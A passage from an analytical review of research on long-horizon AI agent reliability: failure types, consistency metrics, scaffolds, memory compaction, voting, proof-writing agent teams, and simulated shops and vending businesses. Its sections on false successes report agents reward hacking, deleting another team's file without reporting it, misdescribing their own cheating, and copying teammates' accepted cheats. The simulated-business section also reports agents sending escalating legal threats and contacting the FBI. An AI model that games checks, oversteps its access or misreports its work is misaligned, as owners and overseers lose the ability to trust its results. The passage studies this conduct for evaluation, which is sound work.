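Their explanation, that success falls quickly because one mistake leads to another, is also doubtful. For a given average error rate, clustered mistakes leave more runs free of errors than scattered ones do.

A model's rank on short tasks doesn't always predict its rank on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B each passed about three-quarters of the shortest tasks, but Llama passed 55% of the longest and Qwen 34%. Another reversal that the paper highlights is less certain, because two tables give different results. GLM-4.5 Air comes first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest in one table, but fourth on both in the other.

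Khanal and colleagues also found that the four strongest models' results varied more than twice as much on long tasks as on short ones, while the weakest models' results varied less. They interpret high variation on long tasks as a sign of ability, but most of the pattern follows from how variance depends on the success rate. A pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50%. Variance therefore rises when a model's success rate drops from 94% to 83% and falls when it drops from 18% to 5%.

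Their main practical advice is to divide long tasks into short ones and restart the agent for each. This depends on checking each piece. DeepSeek V3 passed 93% of the shortest tasks, so it would get ten such pieces in a row right only 48% of the time, compared with the 80% it managed on long tasks left whole. If a checker caught every failed piece and the agent could retry each one once from a fresh start, the figure would rise to 95%.

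In a trial run, three models on free accounts ran the short tasks but used up their daily allowance before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. The researchers replaced them with paid models.

### An alarm for breakdowns

Some long runs go wrong in a more dramatic way. The agent repeats itself, contradicts what it found earlier or invents the results of tools, as agents have also done in simulated vending businesses. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect this kind of breakdown from the mix of tools in an agent's last five calls. If $p_i$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$, the entropy of the mix, in bits, is

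$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when all five calls go to one tool, and it rises as they spread over more tools. The detector records a breakdown at the first step where $H$ exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five steps earlier. With five calls, only a few values are possible:

| Last five calls | Highest possible entropy | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 0 | No |
| Two tools | 0.97 | No |
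| Three tools | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector therefore triggers only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, opens a page and writes a summary meets that condition while working sensibly. An agent that keeps repeating one failing call, or alternates between two, never meets it, so the detector misses the repetitive loops that Khanal and colleagues include in their description of a breakdown.

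Their scaffold had a separate loop rule that stopped a run if the agent made three identical calls within six steps. The published breakdown rates are based only on entropy, however, and neither the entropy measure nor the loop rule would detect an agent that changed one word of its search each time.

DeepSeek V3 set off the detector in 19% of its longest runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while the other eight models stayed at 4% or below. Yet these two had the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks, 0.87 and 0.89. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation may be that strong models use a wider range of tools.

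Hand-labelled runs could show how accurate the detector is, but the paper's accuracy table is blank. Until the accuracy is known, the 19% is best read as the share of runs in which the variety of tools used suddenly increased. The researchers propose saving the work and restarting with a fresh context after an alarm, but they have not tested this either.

### Notes that did not help

The second scaffold gave the agent a notepad where it could save a note at any step, and put all the notes into the prompt on every later call. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notepad didn't raise the average score of any of the ten models. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58.

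The notepad probably did more harm than good. Saving a note used one of the 70 steps, and the growing list of notes used up part of the fixed amount of text the model could read over the whole run. The model also received the earlier conversation with each call, so the notes would mostly have repeated text it already had. The experiment had no breaks between sessions, so it provides little evidence about notes that carry facts from one session to the next, as the tea agent's do.

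It is unclear how much of the study applies to the leading agents of late 2026. Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models and expected those to be more reliable. They also ran both Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, although Sinha and colleagues had found that thinking protects models from the effect of their own earlier mistakes. The study's success rates are surely lower than those of current frontier agents.

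The contrast between programming and document work is more likely to last, because it reflects how many steps each kind of task takes, though with stronger models it may appear only on much longer tasks. The notepad result is harder to generalize because it depends on tight limits and on how well each model takes notes.

### Seven types of failure

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail on long tasks. Their test, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so buying wireless headphones for under $200 is eight actions long even if an agent takes fifty. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together.

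GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 1,137 of 3,132 runs, or 36%. As tasks got longer, success rates fell slowly at first, then sharply, and the sharp drop came at a different length in each domain. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three.

Some of the drop on websites and operating systems comes from how the researchers chose their tasks. They started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had just solved. Some of those successes must have been lucky, so the agent would have failed some of the same tasks on a second try even at their original length.

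A language model then read the record of each failed run and chose a cause from a list of seven. The researchers illustrate the types with examples like these:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The system refuses a command, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to change permissions on all files "except those of mine", the agent changes every file |
| False assumption | The agent invents a name and email address for a contact form |
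| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Forgetting | The agent filters for new products, then much later puts a refurbished one in the basket |
| Accumulated error | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limit | Figures from the top of a long list drop out of the context window before the agent can compare them |

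Forgetting, where the model fails to act on text that is still in its prompt, is easy to confuse with hitting a memory limit, where the text is no longer there. A larger context window could fix the memory limit but not the forgetting.

To check the labels, two experts independently classified the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with one expert was 0.84. Because this is higher than the agreement between the two experts, the model's labels may reflect that expert's interpretation of the categories. Forty runs are also too few to show whether the model can identify the rarer types of failure.

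Planning errors were the most common cause of failure in every domain. They accounted for 95% of failures with the robot, 79% with databases, 75% on websites and 37% on operating systems. The robot figure is high in large part because the test required the agent to write its whole plan in advance and never showed it the results of its actions. On operating systems, misread instructions caused 26% of failures, the environment 17% and memory limits 15%.

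The two models also failed for different reasons. Memory limits caused 18% of the GPT model's failures but only 2% of Claude's, while the environment caused a third of Claude's. One caption in the paper attributes these figures to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is uncertain which versions produced them.

Wang, Bai and colleagues write that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, since an agent is unlikely to forget an instruction it read two steps ago. But their charts divide failures by domain and model, not by task length, so they don't show how large the effect is.

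The share of failures caused by accumulated errors is even harder to judge. The study attributed 0.1% of failures on operating systems to them and none elsewhere, although compounding mistakes are the usual explanation for why long runs fail. The study's rule for labelling its examples favours the immediate cause of a run's failure. If the judge followed the same rule, it would have labelled an earlier mistake that led to a bad plan as a planning error.

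### Ability has improved faster than reliability

Models' reliability has not improved as much as their capability, according to Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web and handle files. The other was 26 airline-service tasks from τ-bench, left after the researchers excluded 24 with errors.

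Each agent did every task five times. It then faced reworded instructions, tools that failed a fifth of the time, and data in altered formats. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its result. They measured the consistency of outcomes over $T$ tasks as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$. An agent scores 1 on a task that it always passes or always fails, and 0 on one that it passes half the time. Four passes out of five give only 0.36.

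Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

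Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better than older models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability an owner needs in order to review only the doubtful cases. Newer models also broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to run a shop.

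Part of the gap between ability and reliability comes from how consistency is calculated. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency score on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. The calculation does not explain the poor progress in recognising wrong answers on GAIA. Still, the evidence is limited. The study used two sets of tasks with one scaffold each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are not the latest generation.

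Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing something its user did not want. If an agent cheats the same way on every run and the checker accepts the result, its pass^k is perfect.

### Runs that only appear to succeed

A false success can come from a mistake. In one HORIZON run, an agent saw "126 records found" on a page of product reviews, mistook this for the total number of reviews and gave it as the final answer. A false success can also come from cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a check without doing the job.

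The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

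The tracker covers 20 models. The table combines rates from the tracker's front page with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
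| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven lowest places. The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but rates measured on one kind of work don't carry over directly to another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test.

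Cheating is also hard to count. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the records of runs for forbidden actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the model can miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on a language model to judge.

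Asking the agent about its conduct is not a dependable check either. AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it examined on cybersecurity tasks. When its researchers questioned the models afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

When an agent runs unsupervised, a false success costs more than a visible failure. Suppose the tea supplier declines the payment for Monday's order. If the agent notices the failure, it can pay another way that morning and the tins still arrive on Friday. If it records the order as placed, nothing looks wrong until Friday, when no tea arrives and the last tins sell. A new order takes four days, so the shop has no green tea from Saturday to Monday and loses about 18 sales. Meanwhile, the agent may have paid to advertise tea the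 shop doesn't have. The owner would have prevented all of this by checking the supplier's account on Monday evening.

Retries widen the difference between visible failures and false successes. An agent might do a job properly 80% of the time, fail visibly 15% of the time and falsely report success 5% of the time. If the scaffold retries after each visible failure until the agent reports success, the job ends properly about 94% of the time and in false success about 6%. The visible failures only add extra attempts. False successes never trigger a retry, and their share rises slightly because each new attempt can produce one.

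Cheating can also spread when agents work from a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

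Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. A team's scaffold would therefore have to hide rejected work from the other agents as well as keep it out of the finished product.

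## Tests of scaffolds: memory, checking and teams of agents

Vendors often credit the scaffold with raising an agent's score. To test this, researchers can change only the scaffold and keep the model and tasks fixed. An unchanged agent's score also varies from run to run, so a new scaffold has to change the score by more than rerunning the old one would.

### The same model in a different scaffold

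Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison with seven models and three scaffolds on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never trims the conversation. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with search and editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries.

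On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

A few pairings of model and scaffold did make a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, probably because it did not continue replies that the length limit had cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs varied more. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

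*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a much larger gap on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% with a general-purpose one. The two findings are compatible, because Liu and Han compared three mature coding scaffolds on work that suits them. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% when its makers had barely adapted it to the test and 73% when they had fully adapted it. A poor scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score, but the choice between good scaffolds seems to matter much less.

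Small tests can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 shop-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Chance could account for about two of those four.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share would surely have been larger if the three models had differed more. Again, the scaffold mainly affected efficiency. Kimi K3, for example, used half as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that in investment-banking work the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time.

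Web browsing may be different. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings are across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but 0.15 on a set of web tasks, though the web figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

Only 45 of the 492 repair jobs that Liu and Han used would take a person more than an hour. These comparisons are therefore a weak test of memory, which matters most when a run outgrows the context window.

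### What disappears when the context fills up

According to *Slipstream* (2026), models use information less well as their prompts get longer, an effect called context rot, so scaffolds usually start trimming the prompt well before the context window is full. One method, masking, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and actions. Another, compaction, has a model summarize the older conversation.

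*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods against no trimming on SWE-bench Verified. Tool results made up about 84% of the text in a typical turn, so masking had plenty to remove. Both methods left the last ten turns intact. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | No trimming | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
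| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Trimming roughly halved the cost in four of the five cases, and masking did about as well as the cleverer method, summaries. Gemini with thinking turned on was an exception to Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that trimming does not significantly reduce performance. It lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both drops were statistically significant. This result may be the most relevant one, because the leading agents of 2026 run on thinking models.

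Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. That would be expensive in a scaffold with no step limit, because failed runs are already long. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

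Masking has drawbacks too. The conversation still grows, only more slowly, and the right number of turns to keep depends on the scaffold. Keeping ten turns worked well in SWE-agent, but performance dropped sharply with the same setting in another scaffold, OpenHands.

The main danger of a summary is that two different histories can produce the same text, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. A model that sees only the summary "60 tins ordered" can't tell whether the supplier has confirmed the order for Friday or the order is still waiting for a delivery date.

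Compaction is especially likely to drop rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore keep pursuing its goal for weeks after losing its owner's instruction never to promise next-day delivery. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. Most constraints were preserved when they were extracted separately and pinned in the prompt.

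Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiment could hardly have revealed this problem, because their scaffold kept the original task in the prompt throughout and a coding agent can reread a file if a summary leaves out its contents. But if a summary leaves out an instruction that the owner typed into the conversation in March, the agent may have no other copy to reread.

Notes stored outside the context window can also lose conditions when a memory system merges old notes into shorter ones. A supplier's offer of credit "if the owner signs the form" might become "we can pay after delivery". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a condition of this kind went missing in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each note with what its source had authorised stopped the unauthorised actions that resulted.

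When facts changed over time, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that cancelled notes once they were contradicted stayed accurate. The notepad that Khanal and colleagues tested also did not raise scores. Memory seems to help when the scaffold preserves the owner's rules word for word and removes facts that are no longer true.

### Voting on every step

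Having several copies of a model answer the same question may correct mistakes that memory cannot prevent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that collects new answers at every step until one answer leads by $k$ votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it must have received $w + k$ right ones, so that sequence of votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The ratio between the two is always $(p/(1-p))^k$, regardless of $w$. Since every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, the right answer is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely to win overall, and the error rate per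 step is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer:

| Lead required, k | Error rate per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

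The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. On replies of ordinary length the model made a mistake about once in a thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough. The system made every move correctly.

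The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a particular step, voting makes an error on that step more likely. For example, if the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by four votes, the wrong answer wins 84% of the time. One such step is enough to ruin the run.

Meyerson and colleagues found more repeated errors than chance would produce, mostly in replies that were very long or badly formatted. They discarded those replies instead of repairing them, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

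The method also needs small steps that someone has defined in advance. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any answer would be entirely right, and the correct answer would almost never get two votes. The researchers supplied the strategy to test execution alone, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle.

A tea shop could have several copies of a model vote on which invoices match which deliveries. Voting would be much less useful for choosing a new product, because there may be several good answers and the copies share the same weaknesses. If the stock count is wrong, every copy will vote for the wrong order.

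### Teams of agents and a proof checker

The largest successes of agent teams come from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

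Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The researcher then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the proof. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work and the computer could check each statement separately.

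Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours. A better model may have made the specialised scaffold unnecessary, but the second team also had a head start. People gave it 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. They also gave it definitions and 47 results that the first team had already proved. The second team's scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left and encouraged it to keep going.

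The company Axiom Math worked on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which takes about 15,000 pages and lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Engineers and mathematicians divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks before the agents started, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Lead agents broke up the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass the job of proving it to another agent. The agents wrote so quickly that rechecking their work became a bottleneck, and Axiom's engineers had to build a new storage system during the run.

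People also helped when the published mathematics turned out to be wrong. The agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 argument that the classification relied on, and Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. Mathematicians used Solomon's earlier work to devise another route, and the agents proved the new result it required. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people.

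The proof checker Lean did much of the work a supervisor would otherwise have done. It rejected faulty proofs before other agents could build on them. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, cheats that had passed a weak check spread through the team's shared record. A strict checker also makes repeated attempts effective. An agent that proves a given statement in 20% of attempts has a 99% chance of proving it within 20 attempts, and the failed attempts do no harm.

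Neither project ran the same team without a checker, so the size of this effect is unknown. Meta's AutoformBot, a system that turns mathematics textbooks into Lean, provides some evidence about the other parts of a team. besthub.dev's *Scaling Automated Formalization of Mathematics* reports that AutoformBot's success rate was 51% without the supervisor agent and 57% without the component that analyses failed attempts, both lower than the full system's rate. Without that analysis, agents repeated strategies that had already failed.

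Even Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. In *Maintaining a Large Formalisation Project*, the mathematician Damiano Testa (2026) warns that a wrongly worded statement can undermine everything built on it, and that agents may exploit small loopholes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed their system, LeanMarathon, to review the wording of the main statements before any agent tries to prove them.

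### Goals that no program can check

These projects show that agents can keep a very large piece of work consistent. They are weak evidence that the same teams could run a business, because both projects started from a published proof. The goal was exact and people could list the milestones in advance, whereas no such plan exists for making money.

Feedback is also far slower. Suppose the tea shop sells six tins a day and an advert raises that to seven. If each sale is an independent event, the variance of daily sales equals their average. After $n$ days with the advert and $n$ days without it, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{13/n}$ tins a day. The improvement of one tin reaches twice the standard error when $n$ is 52, so the agent would need 104 days to learn that much about a single advert.

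In that time, an agent in the Fermat project could have made a huge number of failed attempts at no cost beyond computing, whereas a shop pays for every product line that does not sell. A proved theorem also stays true, while a price that works now may lose money six months later.

Ordinary code can reliably check some parts of the business, such as whether a payment matches an invoice and whether a price covers the cost of the goods. When a check fails, the scaffold can retry routine work or ask for the owner's approval. These checks cannot show whether customers will want the tea. A second agent acting as manager may catch a careless plan, but it has no more information about future sales than the first agent.

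## Simulated businesses and economies: profit and misconduct

At the tea shop, an agent would need 104 days to find out whether a single advert works. Researchers can simulate that many days in a few hours, then run the same agent in the same shop again and compare the results. The suppliers and customers are simulated too, so nobody loses money if the agent cheats them.

### A vending machine and $500

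Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they gave each of nine language models $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The machine cost $2 a day, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay for ten days in a row.

The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. It directed a second agent that did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each tool call took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

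These jobs are simple, but it was difficult to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages while seeing only about the last 20,000 words of the run. Each model had five tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, counting unsold stock, but its worst result was $476 and in at least one run it sold nothing. It made a profit in three of its five runs, while o3-mini made a profit in four, though its average net worth was much lower, at $907.

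For comparison, one person with no practice finished with $844, but this is a weak benchmark for human ability because the person played only once, for five hours. The person had reached only day 67 when the time ran out, while o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average. Per day of sales, the person made about $5.10 in profit and o3-mini about $4.70, so o3-mini's higher total came from selling for more days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about $17 a day and was clearly ahead of both in total and daily profit.

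Most breakdowns began when the agent ordered the machine restocked on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. The restocking failed because the goods arrived later that day. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them.

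Backlund and Petersson tested whether these failures were linked to the agent's working memory filling up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.17. With so few models, this is weak evidence, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more memory. The run records also suggest a different cause, a false belief about the state of the shop that the agent never checked.

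Removing the daily fee did not help GPT-4o mini sell more. Without the fee, the model tended to keep waiting for the next day.

### Difficult suppliers and rising scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal. Deliveries come late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the usual score is an average over five runs.

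In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000 in early 2026, according to Futurism. Opus 4.7 later made $10,937, and Opus 5 made $11,182. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The record score rose by $822 a month, based on a linear fit.

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and buy at good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. So among the leaders, scores now depend more on how well an agent buys and prices its goods than on whether it avoids the kind of breakdown seen in 2025.

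The company calculated that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. That figure is an estimate of what is possible, and nobody has earned that much in the game. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of it. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it will reach $63,000 in nearly five years, but growth may not stay linear.

Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than Opus 5 made. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422, about what Gemini 3 Pro had made a year earlier. Grok, by contrast, rose from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

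Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when the testers lowered its reasoning effort. Their explanation is that long reasoning fills the context window sooner, so the scaffold has to summarize the conversation more often and the agent forgets more. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 went through more than twice as many summaries. If they are right, the information loss from summarizing that appears in coding tests can also cost a business money.

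Model fees also narrow GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra is ahead by about $380.

### An online shop that can grow

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of an online shop for 365 simulated days. It uses 98,843 real products and a year of real demand data from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time.

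The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop pays the supplier at once but may wait up to a week after delivery for the customer's money, so a burst of sales can leave it short of cash. Refunds and bad reviews also come long after the agent chose the product that caused them. The agent can act every twelve simulated hours, or 730 times in the year.

The researchers tested eight models with two scaffolds. ReAct is a minimal loop, and Hermes adds code execution, planning and a richer memory. They ran each model three times with each scaffold, for 48 runs in total. For comparison, three people who had never run an online shop each played the full year over five days, and the researchers also tested a simple program with fixed rules.

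| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of three | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| Fixed-rule program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% |

The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 27.3% of what the people had. Six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the fixed-rule program, which did little more than remove products that had stopped selling or had supply problems and add replacements from the daily market report.

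The 27.3% is uncertain. Qwen's three runs differed so much that the standard error of their average is about 19,000 yuan, so the range within one standard error is 19% to 36% of the human figure. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than Qwen with Hermes but better across the two scaffolds combined.

People outperformed the agents by selling more. They had nearly five times as many orders as Qwen, though their average order was worth about the same and they kept a smaller share of it as profit. They moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, and changed what they sold with the seasons. Some of the agents hardly changed their price range all year.

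Many agents also went through periods when they often did nothing. Shi and colleagues took each operator's least active 30 days and measured the share of its chances to act in which it used at least one tool. The share was 100% for the people and 22% for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes. But more active operators did not always make more money. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct scored 99.4% and made less than Qwen. The fixed-rule program also acted at every chance.

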